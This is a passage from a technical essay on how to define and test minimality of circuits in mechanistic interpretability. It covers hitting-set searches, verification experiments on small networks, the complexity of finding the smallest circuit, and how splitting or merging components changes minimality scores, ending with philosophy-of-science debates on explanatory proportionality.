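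In the example, removing $a$ and $e$ together breaks the behaviour, and so does removing $b$ and $e$ together. A faithful circuit therefore needs a member of $\{a, e\}$ and a member of $\{b, e\}$, and the smallest such circuit is $e$ alone. In general, the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Finding it is the minimum hitting set problem, which is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers often handle it well.

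Finding every blocking set would take too long, so the algorithm tests single components first, then pairs, then triples. It computes the smallest set of components that covers the blocking sets found so far. Any faithful circuit must cover these blocking sets and perhaps others, so no faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. If the set is itself faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit and the search can stop.

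A lower bound on circuit size also shows how far a greedy circuit could be from the smallest one. If the greedy circuit has 12 components and the bound is 12, no smaller circuit exists. If the bound is 9, the smallest circuit has at most three fewer components.

### Sizes and run times

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tests these methods on small image networks, where a verification program can prove that a property holds for every input in a range. The first experiment runs two versions of the single-pass greedy search. One checks faithfulness on a few sample images, and the other proves it for every image within a small distance of those samples. The experiment measures faithfulness by how much the circuit's score for the correct class differs from the model's. For TaxiNet, which predicts control values for a taxiing aircraft from runway images, it compares the predicted values instead.

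| Network (task) | Components | Size, sampled | Time, sampled | Sampled circuits that stay faithful nearby | Size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
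| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sizes and times are averages, over at least 100 small batches of images for each network. A filter is a group of neurons that looks for the same pattern all over an image. (The paper gives the number of MNIST neurons as 31 in some places and 34 in others, but the layers add up to 34.)

The sampled circuits are smaller on average because they have to match the model on fewer inputs. On MNIST, the proven circuits contain an average of 4.1 neurons that the sampled ones lack, and the sampled ones contain 0.8 that the proven ones lack. The extra neurons seem idle on the sample images, but most of the sampled circuits stop matching the model when the images change slightly. Whether a component is idle depends on the inputs, so a search that tests fewer inputs will find more idle components. Proven circuits take longer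 to find. The CIFAR-10 search takes about 50 minutes with proof and a quarter of a second with sampling.

The second experiment compares the kinds of minimality on 50 MNIST images, one at a time. Circuits must be faithful on nearby inputs and across a range of replacement values. The quasi-minimal search was fastest but produced the largest circuits. The greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones, and the search through blocking sets was slowest and came closest to the smallest possible size. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound, as expected if faithfulness was monotonic, and some greedy circuits matched the bound. With blocking sets of up to three neurons, each image still required thousands of proofs, spread over 14 parallel workers.

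In one run the method returned a circuit with no components, which the paper excludes as a vacuous case. A plausible reason is that the replacement values came from images almost identical to the original, so replacing every component barely changed the score. The empty circuit met the standard but explains nothing about how the network recognises the digit.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

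The obvious way to find a cardinally minimal circuit is to test every subset. The 34 neurons of the MNIST network have about 17 billion subsets, and the 156 heads and feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 small have about $9 \times 10^{46}$. A more efficient method might avoid most of these tests, and whether one exists is a question in computational complexity theory.

Adolfi and colleagues define a range of problems that a circuit researcher might want to solve in multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers. One example is finding a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. They work out how the computation each problem requires grows with the size of the network. Many of the problems are intractable, meaning that under standard assumptions no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Many remain intractable even when certain features of the network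 or circuit are small, and accepting an approximately smallest circuit doesn't make the search tractable in general.

These worst-case results mean that no fast, general search can guarantee finding the smallest circuit, so a published circuit found by such a search may not be the smallest. A search may still find the smallest circuit in a particular trained network, as the blocking-set method sometimes does in small ones.

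Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find, with a binary search. The search puts the components in order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search tries removing a larger block, and if not, a smaller one. It halves the interval each time until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 checks, compared with 32,000 for a single greedy pass and up to about 500 million for repeated passes.

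This speed greatly reduces the quality of the result. On the XOR network with its components in numerical order, the procedure first removes $v_1$ to $v_3$ and then $v_1$ alone, and both removals break the circuit. It stops after these two checks and returns all six components, including the idle $v_6$. Guaranteeing that a circuit contains one essential component does little to ensure that the others are needed.

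*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when an input, such as a sensor or a data field, can be removed from a fixed decision system without changing any of its decisions. When a compact program computes the system's scores, checking that a single input is removable is coNP-complete. Roughly, one pair of cases that differ only in that input but lead to different decisions is enough to prove that the input matters. Proving that it doesn't matter requires ruling out every such pair, and no known method does that efficiently in general. Choosing a set of inputs within a budget can be harder still.

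The results are about a system's inputs, not its internal parts, so they neither extend nor correct those of Adolfi and colleagues. One example resembles the MNIST experiment. A digit classifier that takes an image as 16 blocks needs only 11 to keep its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 if every combination of block values is possible. Simas shows that when every combination of inputs is possible, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set, which consists of the inputs that can each change the decision on their own. Circuits have no such guarantee, since the XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits even though faithfulness there is defined over all possible inputs.

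### A statistical test for unnecessary edges

The definitions so far depend on a threshold that separates faithful from unfaithful circuits. Shi and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by comparing each edge in the circuit with presumably useless edges that they add to it at random.

They measure the effect of removing an edge $e$ from a circuit $C$ as

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|$$

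where $s$ is the score on the task, such as the logit difference, $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ with right answers $y$. Taking the absolute value for each input before averaging prevents gains on some inputs from hiding losses on others. The score of Wang and colleagues averages first, so it can miss such changes.

The null hypothesis, the claim that the test assumes until the data contradict it, is that the edge matters, meaning that removing it has a larger effect than removing a reference edge in more than 90% of random comparisons. A circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, since that edge is then considered unnecessary. With many edges, some rejections would occur by chance, so the test divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of edges tested. The indirect-object circuit has 963 edges, so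 the level for each is about 0.005%. With 10,000 reference edges, the test then rejects the hypothesis for any edge whose effect exceeds that of fewer than about 8,880 of them.

Two of the six circuits tested come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four come from studies of trained models, including circuits for induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text), the docstring task (predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation), and the greater-than task (completing a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year).

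| Circuit | Model | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the share of a symbol | Compiled | 5 | Passes |
| Reverse a sequence | Compiled | 11 | Passes |
| Induction | Two-layer transformer | 6 | Passes |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer | 24 | Disputed |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 235 | Fails |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 963 | Fails |

The docstring circuit passes the test in the paper's main table, but an appendix contradicts this, stating that only the induction and compiled circuits pass and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from the reference edges. The paper also notes that a few docstring edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness, and attributes this to the reference edges having almost no effect. If the reference edges have no effect, an edge with even a tiny effect passes.

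Both circuits in GPT-2 small fail the minimality test. The greater-than circuit can lose about half of its edges without becoming less faithful, while the indirect-object circuit can lose about a fifth. Larger circuits are less likely to pass, because a single unnecessary edge is enough for failure and a circuit of 963 edges has many that could be unnecessary. Passing is also weak evidence of minimality, because the test assumes that each edge matters unless the data show otherwise, and a small sample of reference edges may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

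The test removes one edge at a time, so it is closest to local minimality, but it uses a comparison instead of a threshold. Like local minimality, it can miss parts of a circuit that can be removed only together. In the XOR network, it would flag $v_6$ but none of $v_1$ to $v_5$, because removing any one of those alone changes the output.

### The graph stays fixed

These definitions all rank subsets of a single graph, so a circuit is minimal only relative to other selections of the same components. The sizes of 15.8 neurons on MNIST and 19.2 filters on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be compared directly.

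The stricter definitions rule out more kinds of unnecessary components, from single idle ones to groups whose effects cancel. But none of them compares a circuit with a coarser description of the same components. The three heads in the earlier example matter only through their total, yet they form a cardinally minimal circuit if faithfulness requires all of that total. A circuit that treats them as one unit belongs to a different graph, so it isn't a smaller subset of the original.

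## What happens to minimality when components are split or merged

The definitions so far all rank circuits within one fixed graph, but analysts can draw that graph in many ways. They can represent an attention head as one node, as a node for each of its three inputs, or as a node for each of the hundreds of numbers it writes into the residual stream. Redrawing the graph doesn't change the network, but it can change whether a circuit passes or fails, and it can change the circuit's reported size more than tenfold.

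### One component in k parts

Suppose that knocking out one component of the indirect-object circuit lowers the circuit's logit difference by 1.0, whatever else the experimenter has removed. That is 28% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so the component easily passes the minimality test of Wang and colleagues. Now suppose an analyst redraws the graph with $k$ separate parts in place of this component. The example is invented, and the results below come from arithmetic, not an experiment. Whether the parts pass the test depends on how their effects combine.

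The parts might form a chain, in which each part needs the output of the one before. Knocking out any one of them loses the whole 1.0, so every part scores 1.0 with $K$ empty, however many parts there are.

The $k$ components might instead be interchangeable copies, any one of which is enough. As in the OR example, each copy scores 0 when $K$ is empty but 1.0 when $K$ contains the other $k-1$ copies, so every copy again passes for any $k$.

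The parts might instead be additive shares, each contributing $1/k$ to a sum. Each share then scores $1/k$ no matter what the experimenter removes first. Every published head scores at least 1% of 3.56, or 0.0356. If that is the pass mark, 28 equal shares all pass, since each scores about 0.0357, but 29 all fail, since each scores about 0.0345.

| How the parts combine | Score with $K$ empty | Highest score for any $K$ | How many parts can pass at 1% |
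|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.0 | 1.0 | Any number |
| Interchangeable copies | 0 | 1.0 | Any number |
| Equal additive shares | $1/k$ | $1/k$ | Up to 28 |

Additive shares are the only case in which a finer division causes a failure, and there the failure can lead a researcher to the wrong fix. If all 29 shares fail, the test classes each one as irrelevant, and the usual response to an irrelevant component is to delete it. Deleting one share doesn't change the scores of the others, so the remaining 28 still fail, and if the researcher keeps deleting them, the circuit loses the full 1.0. The right response is to merge the shares back into one component, which would pass. A researcher can't learn this from the minimality score, because it only compares a circuit with and without a part.

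A separate faithfulness check would eventually stop the deletions, but not at a sensible point. If the researcher tolerates a total loss of 0.5, she can delete any 15 of 30 equal shares, or any 50 of 100. She is left with an arbitrary half of something she would have had to keep whole if she had counted it as one component.

The number of shares that can pass also depends on the component's worth. Equal halves of a component worth only 0.04, such as either of the two weakest backup heads, would both fail.

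All three patterns have rough counterparts in a transformer. A head has to attend to the right word and copy the right information from it, so splitting a head into those two jobs gives something like a chain. The backup name movers are imperfect copies of the name movers. Additive shares occur throughout the model, because the residual stream is a sum. Each feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 small adds up the contributions of 3,072 neurons. If a sublayer's total effect were 1.0 and spread evenly over them, each neuron would contribute about 0.0003, roughly a hundredth of the pass mark.

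Merging components can raise the minimality score. By the published figures, the S-inhibition head 7.3 scores 0.19 after the other three heads in its class are removed, while removing all four from the intact circuit as one unit would give a score of about 2.4. The four heads pass the test separately and would also pass as one unit, so the test is no reason to prefer either way of listing them.

### A pair that passes as two components and fails as one

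Splitting a component into parts with opposite effects can produce parts that score higher on minimality than the original. For example, a component with an effect of 1.0 could split into parts with effects of +3.0 and −2.0. Because the minimality score is an absolute value, the parts would score 3.0 and 2.0. Similarly, a component with no effect can split into two parts that both appear necessary.

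Niels and Iván built an example of this kind during the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS). Their network outputs the sum of its three nodes' outputs. Node A performs the task perfectly alone. The other two nodes ignore the input, and one always outputs −1 while the other always outputs +1. The performance measure $F$ is 1 when the sum is right and 0 when it is off by one. A knockout sets a node's output to zero.

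| Circuit | $F$ |
|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |

The full network is faithful and complete, and it passes the minimality test because removing any one of its three nodes takes $F$ from 1 to 0. Node A alone is also faithful and complete, with one node instead of three.

Now merge the two constant nodes into a single node, O, which always outputs 0. Removing O changes nothing, whether or not A is still there, so O scores 0 for every $K$ and the full network fails the minimality test. The network computes the same thing as before and the test has the same form, but the result changes because the graph has two nodes instead of three.

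Niels and Iván regard this as a defect of the definition. A finer division should expose more removable parts. Here it hides one, because a single removal can take out O but only half of the cancelling pair. The same problem arises when the pair doesn't quite cancel. If the two nodes together output a little noise that slightly harms performance, all three nodes still pass, although A alone would be the more faithful circuit.

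They propose computing the score for every subset of components, not just for single ones. This is close to the definition of subset-minimality, which requires that no smaller circuit inside the circuit is faithful. It fixes the example because removing −1 and +1 together leaves a faithful circuit at either grain. More generally, a circuit that fails subset-minimality at a coarse grain also fails at every finer grain, as long as knocking out every part of a component has the same effect as knocking out the component. If removing a group of coarse components leaves a faithful circuit, then removing all of their parts in a finer graph does too.

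Subset-minimality rules out idle components that a finer division would otherwise hide, but it doesn't rule out unnecessary detail in components that matter. A chain of 2,000 links is subset-minimal because no group of links can be removed, so by this definition it is just as minimal as the single component that the analyst started with.

### When a finer division makes a circuit fail

Niels and Iván also consider the opposite case, in which a finer graph makes a minimal circuit non-minimal. They start again from A, −1 and +1 and add a fourth node, Σ, which sums the two constants before the network adds the result to A. This doesn't change what the network computes. Removing Σ from the intact network removes both constants, so $F$ stays at 1 and Σ seems unnecessary.

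The post calls the four-node circuit "minimal", but this is clearly a slip for "not minimal". The reason given in that sentence is that Σ does *not* have a high score, and the passage is meant to show a minimal circuit becoming non-minimal.

But the formal test that the post quotes doesn't support the corrected sentence. Let $K$ contain only the node −1. The circuit now has A, +1 and Σ, its output is off by one, and $F$ is 0. Removing Σ as well cuts off the +1, and $F$ rises to 1. Σ therefore scores 1 for this $K$, and since one suitable $K$ is enough, all four nodes pass. The reverse case works only if the experimenter removes nothing beforehand, as under local minimality.

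A simpler example works under both. If A is split into a part that produces its whole effect and a part that has no effect, the second part scores 0 for every $K$, so the circuit fails at the finer grain although it passed at the coarser one. This result is correct, because A already had an idle portion, which the researcher can remove in the finer graph but could not separate from the rest in the coarse one.

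Some of the divisions that circuit researchers use are valuable for this reason. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including separate nodes for each head's query, key and value and for each position in the text.

Splitting heads by token position removes a lot of unnecessary detail from a circuit. A head runs at every token of the sentence, but each head in the indirect-object circuit has a role at only one position. When the graph treats each head as one node, a circuit that includes a name mover also includes its activity at every other token. The researcher can leave that activity out when the graph has a separate node for each head at each position.

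Splitting a head's input into query, key and value can also remove connections from a circuit. When Wang and colleagues traced what feeds the S-inhibition heads, they found that the values mattered most and that earlier heads had no significant direct effect on the queries. A graph with one edge from each earlier head to each S-inhibition head would include the unneeded query connection along with the useful one. But the same split also added heads to their circuit. When they looked at the keys separately, they found three heads that had not stood out before (5.8, 5.9 and 0.10), all of which are among the 26 in the final circuit.

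### The same circuit as a percentage

Each of these divisions changes the total against which researchers measure the circuit's size. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues report that the same circuit makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

The smaller figure depends partly on the length of the sentences. If 26 pairs are 1.1% of the total, the network has about 2,400 pairs, which means 16 or 17 positions per sentence. If the sentences were twice as long and the same heads did the same work, the circuit would be about 0.5% of the network without being any simpler.

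Both percentages are correct. The 1.1% reflects a real finding, that each head matters at only one position. But a reader comparing it with another study's 18% could easily and mistakenly conclude that one explanation is sixteen times more concise.

The number of edges also depends on whether the analyst separates each head's query, key and value inputs. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, a head in layer $l$, counting from 0, has $1 + 13l$ possible sources: the input, plus 12 heads and a feed-forward sublayer in each earlier layer. Counting the three inputs separately gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges go into feed-forward sublayers and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. If the analyst doesn't separate the three inputs, the total is 11,611.

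Conmy and colleagues report that their automated search kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges for the greater-than task, or about 0.2%. On the graph with 11,611 edges, the same circuit could be up to 0.6% of the network. Edge counts may differ even between two programs that use equivalent graphs. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared their software with that of Conmy and colleagues in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they had to use proportions of edges because the older program includes some bookkeeping edges that theirs leaves out.

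Listing a circuit's heads is also a different claim from listing its edges. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit form 295 pairs in different layers, where the earlier head can feed the later one. Each head has three inputs, so there are 885 possible edges. Defining the circuit only by its heads keeps all 885, while defining it by its edges can exclude most of them but requires the researcher to specify which heads communicate and through which input.

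Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit with edges but tested it by knocking out whole heads at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues knocked out the edges outside the circuit, the circuit recovered a substantially larger share of the model's logit difference. At the specified positions the median share was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. They found this worrying because this test best matches the published hypothesis. Scores were consistently lower when they ignored differences between positions.

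The docstring circuit also specifies positions, which its original evaluation ignored, and enforcing them changed the scores a good deal. Miller and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that the circuit does important computation at positions outside the published description. They recommend testing a circuit in the units used to describe it, by knocking out edges if the circuit is a set of edges and enforcing positions if it specifies them. That seems right for minimality too, because a minimality score for a whole head is no evidence about its individual edges.

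This practice isn't standard. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies by the units they used, whether they intervened on nodes, edges or paths, whether they separated token positions, and several other choices. No two used the same combination.

Researchers can divide the network even more finely by treating each complete path from input to output as a unit. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 heads or none, and can use or skip the feed-forward sublayer. This gives $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, even without separating query, key and value. Any circuit a person could write down path by path would include only a tiny fraction of them.

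### Converting nodes, edges and neurons to one size

A benchmark that compares different search methods needs some common measure of size, because one method may return a list of heads and another a list of edges. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, convert everything into edges. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges. Including only some of a node's neurons counts as including the same fraction of each outgoing edge. ("Neuron" here means a single number in the vector that a component outputs.) The size of a circuit $C$ is then

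$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

where $(u,v)$ is an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, $N_u$ is the set of neurons in $u$'s output, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of possible edges gives a percentage.

In GPT-2 small, each component's output has 768 neurons. A head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the inputs of later heads, 12 to feed-forward sublayers and one to the output. Keeping 192 of its neurons, a quarter, therefore adds about 102 edges to the circuit's size. A head in layer 11 has only two outgoing edges, one to the last feed-forward sublayer and one to the output, so by this rule a head in layer 0 is about 200 times as large as a head in layer 11.

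The rule gives the indirect-object circuit 3,641 edges, or 11% of the network's total. The eight backup name movers account for only 312 of these because they are all in the last three layers, while head 0.1 alone accounts for 409. The redundancy makes the circuit look unnecessarily large as a list of heads, but it hardly affects the number of edges.

| Unit | In the circuit | In GPT-2 small | Share |
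|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Heads and feed-forward sublayers, including the 12 sublayers that stay on throughout | 38 | 156 | 24% |
| Heads at one token position | 26 | About 2,400 | 1.1% |
| Edges between heads of the circuit | 885 | 32,491 | 2.7% |
| Edges leaving heads of the circuit (the rule of Mueller and colleagues) | 3,641 | 32,491 | 11% |

The 1.1% is the published figure, and the other shares follow from the layout of the network. They all describe the same heads.

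The conversion counts a head as one edge for each component that could read its output, even if only one of them does. It counts every neuron as 1/768 of a head. This is a reasonable convention for comparing sizes, but it is hard to justify as a measure of how much an explanation contains. Suppose that a head encodes a name along a single direction in its output, and that all 768 neurons contribute a little to that direction. The explanation needs one quantity, but the circuit has to include every neuron, so it is as large as the whole head. If the analyst rotated the coordinates so that the direction lined up with one axis, the same quantity would count for 1/768 as much.

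The rule does solve one problem with a plain count of components, which rises from 1 to 768 when an analyst divides a head into its 768 neurons. The weighted count stays at 1 because each neuron counts as 1/768, so listing a head's parts doesn't make the circuit look larger.

For the same reason, the rule doesn't penalise unnecessary detail. A circuit that names one head is the same size as a circuit that lists all of that head's neurons. The measure favours the finer description, because an analyst can rewrite any circuit of whole nodes as a circuit of edges or neurons of the same size, and then trim it where possible. Mueller and colleagues found that methods that select nodes did poorly, and suggest this is likely because each node brings many edges with it. As far as that explanation is right, the result reflects the conversion rule and doesn't show that heads are the wrong units for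 an explanation.

The effect is strongest for the smallest circuits. The benchmark evaluates circuits at a series of maximum sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, which is 32 edges in GPT-2 small. A single head in layer 10 has 39 outgoing edges, so only components in the last layer fit under that limit. Mueller and colleagues ran their node-based method on neurons because using whole components would have left the circuit empty at several of these sizes.

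They describe their treatment of minimality as useful mainly for relative comparison, not as an absolute measure. Their conversion compares circuits across levels of granularity, but it isn't meant to determine which level to use. They leave open how to build circuits from more meaningful units, which might exist at several levels at once.

### What the test was for

It may be unfair to expect a minimality test to choose the units. Wang and colleagues meant theirs to catch irrelevant components, and they concluded only that they "did not interpret irrelevant nodes". They chose attention heads as nodes before running any test, and didn't claim that the test justified this choice. They note that using heads makes their circuits coarser than those in earlier work, where the nodes were features (meaningful directions in the network's internal space).

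Conmy and colleagues describe three steps that circuit researchers tend to follow. First, researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. Next, they choose the grain, which gives them a graph of the network. Finally, they knock out parts of the graph to remove as many unnecessary components and connections as possible. A minimality test belongs to this last step, when the grain has already been chosen. If the explanation turns out to be too detailed, the fix is to change the grain, and Conmy and colleagues say that researchers do go back and repeat the process with a different one.

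This defence works well for the chain and the interchangeable copies. Neither contains anything irrelevant, so a test for irrelevance should not flag any part, however finely an analyst divides them.

It is less convincing for the constant pair. The nodes −1 and +1 together do nothing for the task, but the test detects this only if the analyst drew them as one node. The additive shares cause the opposite error, since all 29 fail the test individually although together they are worth 1.0. In both cases, the answer to the narrow question of whether the circuit contains anything irrelevant depends on the earlier choice of units. Testing groups of components as well as single ones removes much of this dependence, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

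The workflow also has no test for the choice of grain, although its last step has tests with formulas and thresholds. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers repeat the steps until they are satisfied with the explanation. A failed test gives them a reason to go back, but a circuit divided too finely will often pass. The obvious extra check is to merge some components, such as the four S-inhibition heads, and run the test again. If the circuit passes at both grains, the researchers have two minimal circuits of different lengths, and the minimality score doesn't determine which one to report.

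## Removing irrelevant parts versus choosing the right level of detail

Philosophers of science have debated choices in other fields that resemble the choice between one entry for the four S-inhibition heads and four separate ones. For instance, an ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes and leave out where each fox hunted. Few philosophers object to leaving out those details, but they disagree about what justifies it and whether including them would make the explanation worse or only longer.

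### Woodward's version of proportionality

Much of the debate starts from interventionism. On this view, one variable causes another if an idealised experiment that changes the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second in at least some circumstances. A knockout is roughly such an experiment. This condition is easy to meet, and *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) treats it as a minimum. Two causal claims can both meet it and still differ in how much they explain.

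He distinguishes claims that imply a dependence that doesn't exist from claims that leave out one that does. On his reading, "the scarlet colour made the pigeon peck" is true but leaves out the other shades of red. Under his proportionality requirement, P*, we should prefer, other things being equal, the true claims about an effect that show more fully what it depends on.

This rule favours "red" over "scarlet" because "scarlet" leaves cases out, but it doesn't penalize excess detail. Woodward imagines a colour variable with a separate value for every shade, and a function that maps each shade to pecking or not pecking. Together they give the full pattern of dependence, so they satisfy P* as well as "red or not red" does. He grants that they are less economical, but P* doesn't measure economy.

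### Conditional irrelevance

What, then, entitles anyone to use the coarse variable? Woodward answers with a condition he calls conditional irrelevance. Let $X$ be the coarse variable, $Y$ the finer variables and $E$ the effect. The finer variables are irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $X$ if

- some interventions on $X$ change $E$,
- some interventions on $Y$ change $E$,
- once $X$ has a given value, no intervention on $Y$ that is consistent with that value changes $E$.

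If a pigeon has been trained to peck at red chips, changing a chip's shade doesn't affect the pecking as long as the chip stays red. Similarly, once a gas's temperature and other large-scale properties are fixed, the positions and momenta of its molecules make almost no further difference to how the gas behaves as a whole.

Three heads that add 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to the logit difference meet the same condition, where $X$ is their total contribution and $Y$ is the list of the three contributions.

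| Intervention | Contributions | Total | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Knock out the first head | 0, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shift 0.5 from the first head to the third | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The knockout changes the split and the total together, so it shows only that the first head matters. The last row holds the total fixed, and changing the split then has no effect. In a real model, an experimenter could look for a second sentence on which the same heads contribute, say, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, and copy all three outputs into the run on the first sentence. The logit difference should stay at 3.0, whereas copying only the first head's output would lower it to 2.3. The minimality tests of Wang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* never hold a coarser quantity such as the total fixed, so they can't detect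 that the split is irrelevant given the total.

Woodward admits that complete conditional irrelevance is an ideal case and may be uncommon. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for a partial version in which some lower-level details still matter once the higher-level facts are fixed. Explanations of neural networks probably need the partial version. For example, if a later head takes its input mainly from one of the three heads, how the total is split among the three will matter a little even when the total doesn't change.

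He claims only that the condition makes the coarse explanation no worse than the fine one, not better, and so permits us to use it.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

An earlier version of the requirement, which Woodward proposed in 2010, did seem to penalize fine detail. It required the states of the cause to correspond one to one with the states of the effect. A variable with a value for every shade fails because scarlet and maroon both lead to pecking, while "red or not red" passes.

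Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this demand can't select high-level variables. She defines a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so the colors and responses correspond one to one, and the rule gives no reason to prefer red. For any effect, a two-valued variable can be built from the exact state the cause was in and any other exact state under which the effect would have been different. Such a variable always passes, however fine its values are.

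On any one sentence, a knockout test gives a head only two settings, its actual output and the replacement. The test therefore can't show how many other outputs would have worked as well as the actual one, just as comparing the effects of scarlet and cyan can't show that any shade of red would have had the same effect as scarlet.

Franklin-Hall then tries to repair the rule for her opponents by also requiring a good variable to cover every way the effect could come about. The repaired rule favours red over scarlet, but it favours "a red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum" over both. For the rabbit shortage, it would call for a variable that groups the foxes with floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes. She says such accounts suffer from "explanatory hypoxia" because they give almost no information about what happened in the case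 at hand.

Preferring stable relationships, those that need few background conditions, does not pull the explanation back down to a lower level, because one can write the background conditions into the variable itself (for example, a red target in good light, or food with enough air moving to carry the smell). This variable matches the effect one to one, covers every case and needs no background conditions, but no scientist would use it. She thinks the problem arises because interventionists accept anything with two possible values as a variable. They need a further limit, which might come from metaphysics (only "natural" properties count) or from human practice. For the latter, she cites John Campbell's suggestion that we prefer variables we can actually manipulate.

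Circuit researchers already follow something like Campbell's suggestion. Attention heads are convenient units partly because the program computes each one separately and an experimenter can switch it off. But this doesn't determine the right level of detail, because an experimenter can switch off a single neuron or a whole layer just as easily.

### The replies

Woodward accepts the scarlet–cyan case as a counterexample to his 2010 formulation and replaces that formulation with P*. P* ranks the scarlet–cyan variable below red because the scarlet–cyan variable omits what the pigeon does at every other colour. He also dropped the one-to-one requirement in response to a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If a function gives the output 6 for both 3 and 22, it seems absurd to count this against the claim that an input of 3 caused the output 6. The new definition therefore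 lacks the part of the old one that would have penalised fine grain.

On lumping, he replies that Franklin-Hall's variable merges several variables into one. An experimenter can show a red target without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would block one route to pecking but leave the others open. A single variable can't represent these differences, so by P* it does worse than three separate ones. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, also defends interventionism, arguing that moderately abstract explanations strike the right balance between specificity and generality.

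The objection to lumping also applies to merging heads. An experimenter can knock out one S-inhibition head and leave the other three running, and an explanation that treats the four as one unit can't represent the result. This is an omission if we want to explain how the network behaves after damage, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires, but not if we only want to explain the intact network's answer.

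Franklin-Hall restricts her argument to coarse and fine descriptions of the same cause. She excludes comparisons between a black box and the mechanism inside it, because an interventionist will always prefer the mechanism: opening the box lets us answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise. The 26-head circuit and the three-step procedure (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) are partly related in this way. Woodward resists the general conclusion that lower-level explanations are always better, on the ground that an explanation has to be one that somebody can actually produce. This protects higher-level explanations of the stock market, which nobody can derive from particle physics. It is a much weaker defence for a neural network like GPT-2 small, because anybody can run the model and record every number in the calculation, so the case for a higher-level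 explanation there has to rest mainly on conditional irrelevance.

### Strevens's two steps

In *Depth*, Michael Strevens treats unnecessary detail as a defect in an explanation. He argues that a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the effect or makes it highly probable. It should leave out details that affect only how the effect happens, not whether it happens.

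The procedure starts from a causal model, which is a set of true statements $M$ from which the effect $e$ follows by a derivation that mirrors the causal process. Two steps follow.

Elimination deletes a whole statement from the derivation of $e$ if $e$ still follows without it. For example, when a brick breaks a window, the derivation doesn't need the brick's colour.

Abstraction weakens the statements that remain after elimination. The derivation uses the brick's exact mass, say 2.31 kg, so elimination can't remove all mention of mass. But the window would also have broken at 2 kg or 3 kg, so "heavy enough, given its speed" can replace the exact figure. In general, abstraction replaces $M$ with a weaker $M'$ that follows from $M$ and still entails $e$.

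Abstraction needs a limit, or it would produce variables like Franklin-Hall's lumped one, "a brick, or a sledgehammer, or an explosion". Strevens limits it by requiring cohesion, which means roughly that all the ways of making the abstract statement true involve the same kind of causal process. According to the review of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his procedure is to find the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

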